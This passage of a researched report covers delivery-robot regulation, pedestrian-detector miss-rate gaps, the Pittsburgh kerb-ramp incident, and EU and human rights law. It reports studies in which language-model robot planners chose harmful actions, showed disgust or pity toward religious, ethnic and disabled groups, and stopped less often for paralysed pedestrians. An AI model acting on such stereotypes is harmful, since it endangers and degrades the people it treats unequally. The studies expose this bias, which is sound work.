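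Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that such duties could reach robots. EU law defines an interpersonal communications service as one that lets people exchange information directly and interactively over a network, unless this is only a minor extra feature. Telepresence robots exist to enable such exchanges. AV1, for example, sits in a classroom in place of a pupil who cannot attend and lets them take part from home. More than 1,600 AV1 robots were active in Europe in December 2021. A care robot that stores a video message at its user's request might also count as a storage service.

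The Council, which represents the member states, has since removed compulsory scanning from its version but kept a duty to assess and reduce risk. Akalin and Giaretta expect companies to monitor widely anyway, because no measure removes all risk and companies will want to show they have done enough.

The argument from the definition is plausible for AV1 but weak for the delivery robot, because any conversation through that robot would be a minor extra. The claim about companies' behaviour is more speculative. Akalin and Giaretta say they want to raise awareness rather than predict the future.

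Much depends on the final text, which the EU had not agreed on by 26 November 2026. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to particular users and known material, with a judge's approval. The Irish presidency of the Council hoped for a deal on 8 December. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, an interim arrangement intended to last until April 2028 lets companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted.

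Parliament's version would prevent routine scanning of every classroom that has an AV1. But if a judge approved a search of one pupil's video calls, the software would also have to examine pictures of the classmates in front of the robot.

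## Equal treatment and free passage

A robot can stay within all its limits on distance, force and data and still treat some people worse than others, even if none of its rules is discriminatory. Its detector may miss people from some groups more often, its planner may choose actions based on stereotypes, and it may block a wheelchair while leaving enough room for people to walk past.

### Whom detectors miss

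Engineers judge a detector by its miss rate, the share of people in a set of pictures whom it fails to find:

$$MR = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}$$

To compare how a detector treats two groups, engineers subtract one group's miss rate from the other's. The miss rate is $FN/(FN+TP)$, where $FN$ is the number of people in the group the detector misses and $TP$ is the number it finds.

Pedestrian detectors have been worse at detecting children than adults for years. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 of the best-performing detectors missed children more often. Training pictures contain fewer children, partly because children are at school for much of the day. Children are also smaller, and they run and bend down more.

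*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street pictures taken from vehicles and drawn from four datasets. The table gives the average miss rates from a later version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

| Group | All pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
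| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap between women and men appeared only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often.

The evidence on skin tone is much less clear. The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed people with darker skin 7.5 percentage points more often. In the later version, the average gap is under half a point, runs in the other direction and is not statistically significant. The paper's skin-tone labels all came from one dataset. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used another dataset with a finer scale of skin tones, and its detector found lighter-skinned people more reliably. This advantage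 appeared in pictures with good natural light but not in those with dim light. A company cannot predict from these studies how its own detector will perform across skin tones, so it has to test the detector itself.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examines posture instead, using eight detectors on pictures of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who had their legs together, held their arms straight or appeared side-on. Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head. Even for the most accurate detector, Cascade R-CNN, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 6.8 percentage points at a setting where the detector missed 5.6% of people overall. On a pavement, people often have their legs together when they stand still to let a robot by, and they appear side-on when they step across its path.

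Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest posture gaps, but a more accurate detector is not automatically fairer across age groups. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, about five times the rate. The least accurate detector missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, less than one and a half times the rate. Neither study labelled wheelchair users, so neither shows how often a detector misses them.

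Many people in these pictures were far from the camera, so a delivery robot looking a few metres ahead should miss fewer people. But a child's size still matters at short range. Suppose that the detector can recognise a 1.8 m adult from up to 5 m away, and that a 1.2 m child must appear as tall in the picture as that adult to be recognised (all invented figures). The detector can then recognise the child only within 3.3 m, which is less than the 3.71 m the robot needs to stop for a running child.

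### What a gap means over 10,000 encounters

Suppose the robot passes 9,500 adults and 500 children (invented figures), and its detector misses them as often as Faster R-CNN, another detector in the same tests.

| | Encounters | Miss rate | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,500 | 5.24% | 498 |
| Children | 500 | 26.06% | 130 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 6.28% | 628 |

Children make up 5% of the encounters but 21% of the misses. At the adults' miss rate, the detector would have missed 26 children instead of 130. The overall miss rate of 6.28% doesn't show this difference. If engineers halved the miss rate for adults only, the overall rate would fall to 3.8%, but the detector would still miss 130 children.

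These totals are higher than a real robot's would be, because a real robot takes many pictures of each person and has to detect the person in only some of them. But the pictures are not independent, since a child behind a bin stays hidden in several pictures in a row.

The company's specification should therefore set a maximum miss rate for each group as well as for everyone together. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one child in 1,000, for example, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters with children and no misses. If children are 5% of passers-by, testers would need about 60,000 encounters on the street. The study's four datasets together contained only 591 labelled children. The company could reach 3,000 encounters sooner by using child volunteers whose parents have agreed, which would also avoid labelling strangers by age or skin colour.

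### Planners that act on stereotypes

A robot that detects everyone can still discriminate when it decides what to do. The risk is greatest with language models, because they learn from text that contains people's prejudices.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues gave language models robot tasks with a description of the person involved. Averaged across the tasks, GPT-3.5 assigned some of the highest probabilities of a harmful action when the prompt described the person as mute, "gypsy", blind, paralysed, having ADHD or a child. In another task, which involved choosing the robot's facial expression when it interacted with someone, Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose disgust for people described as Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish, fear for Arabs and pity for disabled people. It chose happiness or surprise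 for most other people.

Both models were old by late 2026. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, ran a similar test on somewhat newer models. They were following up a US study which found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for human drivers to let them cross.

The researchers had a model describe real traffic pictures in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand and kept 3,157 suitable ones. They then made copies that differed only in an added detail about the pedestrian, such as religion or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Any difference in a model's answers between copies therefore had to come from the added detail.

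Qwen-3 varied most, stopping in 92% of cases when the description left out the pedestrian's gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female and only 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time and for every other disability group at least 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant.

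All four models stopped less often when the pedestrian was paralysed. They may have predicted from the word "paralysed" that the person would not move into the road, although the scene described someone about to cross. That would be a misunderstanding of disability rather than hostility towards disabled people, but the pedestrian would be in the same danger.

In a second test, the researchers first had image-processing models classify whether a pedestrian wanted to cross and whether the car had to stop. When a model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop. The typical stop rate ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as fair-skinned and for none it classified as dark-skinned. That gap matters less than how rarely the model stopped for anyone. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is weaker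 than the first because the scenes themselves differed.

The researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of the second test because it refused to guess people's gender or ethnicity from pictures. The refusal protects people from profiling, but it also kept the researchers from checking the model for bias this way.

These results are not a full replication on current models, because most of those tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters and none was among the strongest of late 2026. Brandao co-authored both papers, so the second is not independent of the first. The small models are still relevant to a delivery robot, which may have to run its software on board.

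On average, the models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was. The company could therefore keep such information from the planner. This would require filtering, because the model that described the 3,346 traffic pictures mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked.

However, the robot must still account for some differences between people, because equal treatment does not always mean identical treatment. A wheelchair user needs a wider gap than an adult on foot, and a child may run. The detection software can pass this information to the language model without labels such as "wheelchair user" or "child", for example as "needs 0.8 m" or "may approach at 3 m/s". For decisions as simple as giving way, a fixed rule for everyone is safer still, because the language model doesn't have to decide.

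### The kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street in Pittsburgh, in her power wheelchair. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing on the kerb ramp on the far side. According to her account, carried by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), the robot had not crossed with the other pedestrians and stayed there as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out of the road by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

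Ackerman was a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, which was testing the robots. The university paused the tests the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The Spoon's *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident* reports that Starship and the university withdrew the robots for review. It also reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said earlier that month that a Starship robot blocked her on a pavement. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots were due back that Friday, four days after the incident.

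A stationary robot can also obstruct people who don't use wheelchairs. The disability rights lawyer Haben Girma (2020) describes meeting one while walking with her guide dog. She hoped the robot would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

The robot on Forbes Avenue hit nobody, so it would have passed a test that counted only collisions. It harmed Ackerman by blocking the kerb ramp, which she needed to get off the road. Most other people crossing could step over the kerb.

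### What pavement-robot laws require

Many early US laws mainly allowed delivery robots to operate. By March 2021, ten states and Washington, DC had explicitly allowed them, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). Florida's 2017 statute, for example, gave a delivery robot on a pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but required it to yield to human pedestrians and not to interfere with them unreasonably.

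A duty to yield works well when two parties are moving towards the same spot, but it is less clear how the duty applies to a robot that is already standing still, since yielding normally means waiting. The ban on unreasonable interference covers a blocked ramp, but a court would apply it afterwards, and a robot cannot use the word "unreasonably" to check whether its position is allowed. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires cities to provide kerb ramps when they build or alter streets. A robot standing on a ramp makes it unusable, so a permit should prohibit robots from stopping there.

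European rules are at an earlier stage. Belgium's road code originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since 2018 the minister responsible for traffic has been able to grant temporary exemptions for trials (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Service Robots*). The researchers criticise such permissions for depending too often on individual decisions. Individual decisions do have one advantage for bystanders, because whoever grants an exemption can attach conditions about kerb ramps and minimum widths.

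The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery and requires manufacturers to assess hazards where people and machines share a space without working together. That description fits a pavement, but the requirement concerns health and safety. A robot that makes a wheelchair user turn back on a quiet street may violate her right to free passage without endangering anyone.

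### Free passage as a condition

The delivery robot's first rule, P1, requires it to make way within five seconds when it blocks someone. The rule takes effect too late if the robot is already somewhere it cannot leave in time. Free passage needs a forward-looking condition that, at every moment, each person must still be able to get past.

Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, developed a method with this form for a different purpose. The rights in their paper belong to the robot. In their example, a cleaning robot has a duty to clean a room and a right, which it need not exercise, to recharge its battery. It can reach the room by going either way around a circular hallway. Both routes let it clean the room, but only the one that passes the charging station preserves its right to recharge, because the other leaves it too little power to get back to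 the station.

In their notation, $\varphi_d$ is the duty, $\varphi_r$ is the right and $h$ is everything that has happened so far. A strategy is "right-aware" if it always fulfils the duty and if, after every $h$ along the way, the robot has some strategy $\sigma_h$ such that

$$\sigma_h \rhd_h (\varphi_d \wedge \varphi_r).$$

From $h$ onwards, $\sigma_h$ guarantees both the duty and the right, however the surroundings behave within the stated assumptions. To find a right-aware strategy, a program treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings. It first works out every state from which the robot can still achieve both goals, then looks for a way to fulfil the duty without leaving those states.

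The condition can be adapted to protect bystanders. Let $\text{Clear}_i$ mean that person $i$ has a wide enough gap and enough time to use it. After every $h$, the robot must have a strategy $\sigma_h$ such that

$$\sigma_h \rhd_h \bigwedge_i \Diamond_{\le T}\, \text{Clear}_i,$$

where $\Diamond_{\le T}$ means "at some point within $T$ seconds" and $\bigwedge_i$ means "for every person $i$". The adaptation changes the original in several ways:

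- The right belongs to someone else. The cleaning robot decides for itself whether to recharge, so it only has to keep the option open. The delivery robot must also notice that a person wants to pass and then make way, so it still needs P1.
- The delivery has dropped out of the formula. The robot must be able to make way even if the food arrives late or not at all.
- There is a time limit, because a wheelchair user who can get past in an hour does not have free passage.
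- One strategy has to work for everybody present. Otherwise the robot might be able to make room for any one of them only by blocking another.

Suppose scaffolding narrows the pavement to 1.1 m for 12 m, and $T$ is 10 seconds (all invented figures). The robot is 0.6 m wide, so it leaves at most 0.5 m, and the wheelchair cannot pass it anywhere in the narrow part. If the wheelchair user enters when the robot has nearly reached her end, the robot has to reverse almost 12 m. At 1 m/s that takes about 12 seconds, which is longer than $T$. P1 would apply only once the two had met, when the robot could no longer obey it. The new condition keeps the robot from entering unless it can be sure that nobody will come in from the other end.

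The condition should cover everyone who might arrive, not only the people the robot has detected. The company could mark kerb ramps and narrow stretches on the robot's map as places where it must never stop. This ban would have protected Ackerman even if the robot had not detected her, and it gives the same protection to everyone else a detector tends to miss.

Zhu and De Giacomo prove that adding rights leaves the problem in the same complexity class as finding a strategy for the duty alone. But the calculation can still take a very long time, because the running time in that class can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as $2^{2^n}$ for a specification of length $n$. A company could therefore more realistically apply the method to a simple model of one type of place, such as a ramp or a narrow stretch, than to a whole city. As with the proofs about enforcers, the guarantee depends on the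 model matching the street.

### Whether dignity can be specified

A robot that followed Mistral's choice and showed disgust at a Muslim passer-by would wrong them by treating them as worth less than other people, even though it would not injure them, record them or block their way. A requirement of dignity should cover this kind of wrong but is hard to test.

*Engineering Dignity* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, proposes a framework called Dignity-by-Design. It has four principles, each with things to measure:

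- Informed engagement: people can understand what the robot is doing and will do next. One measure is how often they predict its next action correctly.
- Override and recovery: people can stop, refuse or question the robot without suffering for it. One measure is the override ratio, the number of times people halt the robot divided by the number of actions it starts.
- Affective transparency: the robot does not use simulated feelings to manipulate people. One measure is how often it discloses that the feelings are simulated.
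- Contextual autonomy: people can adjust how independently and how familiarly the robot behaves. One measure is how often they do so.

The argument for measuring is that engineers tend to ignore what they cannot check. Physical safety became a routine part of engineering once people agreed on quantities such as force and distance, and the preprint aims to do the same for dignity. It proposes measuring the conditions that make violations more or less likely, rather than dignity itself. Its stated limitations are that nobody has tested the framework, companies can game some of the measures, and ideas of dignity vary between cultures.

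A more basic problem is that the numbers are ambiguous. If factory workers seldom stop a robot, it may be working well, or they may fear that stopping it will count against them. The preprint describes this fear and recommends reading the measures together and in context. That helps in a factory, where somebody can ask the workers, but passers-by have usually left before anyone can question them.

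The framework was also designed for people who work or live with a robot. Its three examples are a factory worker, an older person at home and a professional who uses AI for decisions. Ackerman called the prospect of such an encounter "dehumanizing", but she had no way to override the robot. Her case would not have raised the override count, so by that measure nothing would seem to have gone wrong.

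Whether an act is degrading depends partly on what it means to the people involved. Speaking slowly and loudly is merely annoying if a robot does it to everyone, but insulting if it does it only to wheelchair users. Force and distance are different, because a collision above the force limit is dangerous whatever anyone thinks of it.

The company can still specify part of dignity as a list of prohibitions. The preprint draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, which rules out some acts however efficient they are. For the delivery robot, the list could include showing disgust or pity, commenting on people's bodies, and using film of someone's fall for entertainment. A tester can check each of these. No such list is complete, so the company should also print a contact number on the robot and have a person read every complaint. The company can then use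 the preprint's measures to raise further questions, but it should never dismiss a complaint because of a good score.

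## What human rights law asks of makers, operators and states

Unless a law requires these precautions, a delivery company can choose whether to test how well its detector recognises children or to keep its robots off kerb ramps. Human rights treaties do not bind the company directly, because companies cannot join them, so a bystander's treaty rights affect it only through what states do.

### Whom the treaties bind

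These treaties require states to protect people from one another. In *X and Y v the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability who lived in a privately run care home. Dutch law required the victim to make the complaint herself, which she was unable to do. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Netherlands had violated her right to respect for private life. Although no official had harmed her, a gap in the law had left her without effective protection.

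The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe this duty to protect as a standard of conduct. If the delivery robot hits the child, the state has violated the child's rights if it failed to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such harm, not merely because the collision happened. The child therefore has one claim against the company, under national law, and another against the state, which must make and enforce that law.

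The most relevant treaty for the wheelchair user is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to remove obstacles to access in public places, including roads, and to act against discrimination by private companies. The EU and all its member states have joined it, while the United States has signed but never ratified it. A city council counts as part of the state under the treaty, so it cannot justify licensing robots that block wheelchairs by arguing that only the national government joined.

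### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, drafted the Guiding Principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the Principles, states should protect people's rights, companies should respect them, and people whose rights a company has harmed should have a remedy. The Principles apply to companies of any size but create no new obligations in international law, so a robot maker that ignores them does not violate a treaty by doing so.

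States can turn the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into binding rules. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights. Most robot start-ups are far too small for such laws to cover, so the Principles may bind them only through a city's permit or purchase contract. Under the Principles, states should use contracts in this way and monitor companies that provide services on their behalf.

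To follow the Principles, a company needs a public commitment to respect human rights, a way to remedy harm it causes, and a process for human rights due diligence. The commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2*, which reprints this part of the Principles, adds that companies must "know and show" that they respect rights. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 17* divides due diligence into four steps: assess actual and possible harm, act on the findings, track the results, and tell people what the company has done. The company then repeats these steps, because a robot's routes, its software and the people it meets all change.

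The Principles set out this cycle for companies. A city has the state's duty to protect people instead, but it can follow the same steps when it licenses robots.

| Step | Robot maker | City that licenses the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Ask wheelchair users, blind people and parents to try passing the robot, and test the detector on each group. | Measure the pavements and map the kerb ramps on the proposed routes. |
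| Act | Repair the detector, or stop selling the robot for narrow pavements. | Exclude narrow streets and ban stopping on ramps in the permit. |
| Track | Collect reports of incidents from every operator. | Run its own complaints line and compare it with the companies' figures. |
| Tell people | Publish the miss rate for each group. | Publish the incidents and the reasons for renewing or refusing a permit. |

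Tracking needs more than one source of information. Suppose the company's robots hold up wheelchair users 27 times in three months, and only four of those incidents lead to complaints. If the maker counts only complaints, it will miss the other 23. Short video clips of long stops could reveal some of them, and a survey of wheelchair users could reveal others.

Due diligence also covers harm a company does not cause itself. If the maker's detector misses the child, the maker has caused or contributed to the injury. If an operator ignores the manual and sends the robot down a pavement 1.1 m wide, the harm is still linked to the maker's product. Under the Principles, the maker should then use whatever influence it has. It could put a minimum pavement width in the sales contract, or program the robot not to take such routes.

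A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Under the Principles, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The Principles also rule out offsetting, so the maker cannot excuse blocking a wheelchair user by pointing to the medicines its robots deliver to other disabled people.

Chicago has reversed part of this cycle by letting delivery robots operate while it is still assessing their risks. According to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, the city licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched there in September 2025. Both are in a pilot programme to assess "benefits and risks", which ends in May 2027 unless the council changes the date. Over 4,600 people have signed a petition to halt the robots until the city has evaluated their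 effects and made rules. The petition form has an optional field for incidents, and the organiser says people have raised concerns about privacy, collisions with infrastructure and blocked pavements.

Altiorem's *Guiding principles on business and human rights* summarises the Principles as saying that due diligence should start as early as possible in a project, but here the robots were running among pedestrians before anyone had finished assessing the risks to them. A pilot can still reveal problems that are hard to predict, and a fixed end date gives companies a reason to behave well. The petition is a poor substitute for the city's own records, because people who already oppose the robots are more likely to sign it.

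### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure that the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them, so it would fully cover a security robot working for a city's police.

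Each party can apply the treaty's obligations to other private companies or take other suitable measures to deal with them. The treaty database that holds the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three choices. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

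On 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the UK and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it and it was not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states. The convention then comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the last required ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, it would come into force on 1 April 2027.

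Even then, the convention would not let the adult on the pavement take the delivery company to an international court. It sets up a conference of the parties, not a tribunal, and leaves remedies to each country.

### The EU's two routes

The EU regulates robots' makers more directly, mainly through product law. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must assess a machine's risks and meet a list of health and safety requirements before selling it. The requirements are broad, so manufacturers usually rely on harmonised standards for the details. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a robot complies with one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't.

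The AI Act of 2024 adds a second route, which concerns rights as well as safety. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body has to assess, such as some machines and medical devices (Annex I), or because it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as recognising people by their faces or selecting job applicants (Annex III). Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight.

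### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Originally, both sets of duties would have applied directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B with effect from 27 July 2026. Only a few of the AI Act's articles, on classification, testing in real conditions, amendments to other laws and final provisions, now apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products.

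The makers' duties will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to it by delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
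| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Section A products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

For about 18 months, a maker may therefore be able to sell a robot under the Machinery Regulation without meeting the added AI requirements. The robot must still be safe, but the maker may not yet have to check a detector's training data for bias.

How far the new requirements will protect rights depends on the Commission. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which cover fundamental rights, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Yet the Omnibus calls them "health and safety requirements". Read narrowly, that phrase would cover a detector that misses children but not a robot that treats disabled people worse without injuring them. The broader reading has better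 support, because the Omnibus also requires the Commission to keep a consistent level of protection and take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include protecting fundamental rights.

The Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over several other parts of the AI Act. One lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. Another lets equality bodies obtain a system's documents through that authority. If an equality body suspected that a delivery robot's detector missed people with darker skin, it would need a power under some other law to get the test results.

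The European Union justifies the move as a way to avoid overlapping rules. There is a reasonable case for this where both laws contained the same duties, since one inspector who understands machines may do a better job than two who each check half the paperwork. But machinery law had no equivalent to the complaint procedure or the equality bodies' access, so the EU could have removed the overlap without dropping them.

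Under the amended Act, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it only makes a product more convenient or efficient. The delivery robot's pedestrian detector therefore qualifies, but its face-blurring software does not, because a failure would reveal people's faces to strangers without injuring anyone.

Even the detector is high-risk only if the robot needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A maker could argue that a detector no longer evolves if it stops learning before sale. If authorities accepted this, the detector would not have to meet the AI requirements for high-risk systems, although it could miss just as many children as one that keeps learning.

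The Omnibus does mention fundamental rights in its new article on testing. A member state may let makers test AI in machinery on real streets before it goes on sale if it adopts a framework with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Act's testing rules rely on informed consent from participants, so they suit a volunteer in a laboratory better than a passerby who doesn't know that a robot is being tested.

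### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could cause, how humans will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when any of these details change.

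Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess how their use of AI affects fundamental rights, does not cover a company that runs delivery robots on pavements. It applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must also comply. Annex III does not list delivery robots that avoid pedestrians. If a city used the same robot to recognise people by their faces, where the law allowed this, it would have to do an assessment.

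The duty begins on 2 December 2027. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares makers from redesigning products already in use, but it also rewards a company for putting a face-recognising robot on the market in November 2027 instead of waiting a month.

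The Omnibus also makes the assessment easier to complete, and so more likely to get done. Organisations may refer to their existing data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. But an organisation that copies from its data protection assessment may say little about blocked pavements, because a robot can block a wheelchair user's path without processing any data about that person.

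### How a safety assessment differs from a rights assessment

Since the delivery company need not do a rights assessment under the AI Act, it may assume that its safety assessment is enough. The two look for different things:

| | Safety risk assessment | Rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Injury or damage to health | Any interference with a right, such as filming, obstruction or unequal treatment |
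| How it ranks harm | By severity and probability | By gravity, number of people and whether anyone can undo it |
| Whom it consults | Mostly engineers and test laboratories | The people affected, or groups that represent them |
| When it ends | When the remaining risk is acceptable, unless the design or use changes | When the robot goes out of use |

If a robot waits on a kerb ramp on a quiet street and a wheelchair user turns back, a safety engineer would find no harm to measure, but a rights assessor would record a violation of free passage. On a busy street the engineer should find a problem too, because someone stuck in the road in front of the ramp may be in the path of a car.

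Consultation makes such cases easier to find. A wheelchair user would probably mention the ramp early on, but most engineers can step over a kerb and may not think of it. The Guiding Principles call for meaningful consultation with people who may be affected. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require it, and only the Act's non-binding introduction suggests it, so a city could fill in the questionnaire without talking to anyone who uses a wheelchair.

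Rights assessments have no agreed units, so a company can write a long report on dignity without changing the robot. They are also hard to fail if they have no end point. A safety assessment, by contrast, can stop a sale, because a robot that needs 4 m to stop fails a test that allows 3 m.

The company should therefore turn each finding of the rights assessment into a requirement with a test, a deadline and a named person responsible for meeting it. If the requirement is that the robot must not stop on kerb ramps, a tester could check this at every ramp on the robot's map. The safety assessment can then cover the same requirement, instead of being a separate document that the rights team never reads.

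### Engineers' committees and questions of rights

Harmonised standards give engineers' committees a good deal of influence over how much protection people get in practice. In *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), the UN human rights office found that technical standards can either protect rights or undermine them. It criticised standards bodies because companies provide many of the experts, taking part requires a lot of time and money, documents are often hard to obtain, and few participants know much about human rights. It recommended that standards bodies involve civil society and examine how their work affects people's rights.

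Standards committees can affect people's rights by finishing late. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, which had been due to start in August 2026, and the European Union gives the delayed preparation of standards as one reason. Although no committee voted for it, the late standards helped to leave people without the fundamental rights impact assessment for 16 more months.

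The case for standards is also strong. An engineer cannot work out from human rights law whether a robot should keep 1 m or 3 m from a child. A judge who had to decide would call an engineer as a witness, and two judges might accept different distances. With a common test, buyers can compare robots, and a small maker does not need its own biomechanics laboratory.

Disabled people have benefited from precise accessibility standards. A builder can still dispute what a right of access reasonably requires, but a standard for the width of a doorway or the slope of a ramp lets anyone check compliance by measuring. A standard minimum gap for robots that pass wheelchairs would help in the same way.

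The IEC draft's table of "permissible" injury levels combines measurements with value judgements. A committee is suited to making the measurements, but the value judgements should be made by a legislature or another body that the public can hold to account. Even then, the committee would still make some value judgements, because they are hard to separate from the measurements. For example, a committee that chooses an adult-sized dummy for its collision test has decided not to test how a collision would injure a child. Standards bodies therefore also need members who represent bystanders and whose costs are paid.

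The public should at least be able to read the resulting standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. Without access, a pedestrian hit by a robot could not check whether it had violated a standard.

### Whether meeting every standard is enough

A robot maker can make a serious argument that complying with standards the state has accepted is all anyone may ask of it. Rights are broad, and someone has to decide what they require of a machine. If experts have set the stopping distance and the state has accepted their standard, a company that meets it has done what a careful company should do. Asking for "respect for rights" as well gives the maker no way to know when it has done enough, and lets any unhappy pedestrian challenge a decision the state has already made for everyone.

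This argument works fairly well for matters that a standard covers. If the standard sets an adequate distance and the robot keeps it, but a pedestrian still falls against the robot, the company has good evidence that it took care. A rule that nobody could know in advance would also be unfair to the company and might lead robot makers to give up on safety improvements that earn no credit in tests.

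Compliance with a machinery standard does not show that a robot respects rights beyond health and safety. For example, we learn little from it about who watches the robot's video. Standards also apply to a type of robot, not to how a particular robot is used in a particular place. The Starship robot in Pittsburgh could have met every limit on speed and force while it stood on Emily Ackerman's kerb ramp. The maker designs the robot, but the operator chooses where it goes, and no product test can cover every street the operator might choose.

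Standards also reflect what experts knew when they wrote them. A maker that discovers its detector misses crouching children must disclose this even if the official test uses standing children. Similarly, under EU product liability law, a court considers whether a product met safety requirements but can still find it defective if it met them all.

Compliance with a standard should therefore count as evidence only that the company has kept the duties that standard covers. The company could list each right in its specification beside the standards that deal with it. Several rights, including free passage, would have almost no standards beside them, and the company has to do its own assessment of those.

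### What an injured bystander can do in the EU

A collision in Tallinn shows how an injured person can get compensation without first proving who was at fault. On 26 October 2026 a Bolt delivery robot made by Starship entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, according to the city's transport company. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that a bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and up to nine standing passengers were injured when they fell. Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin* reports Starship's explanation that a lit advertisement behind the traffic light made the signal hard for the robot to recognise.

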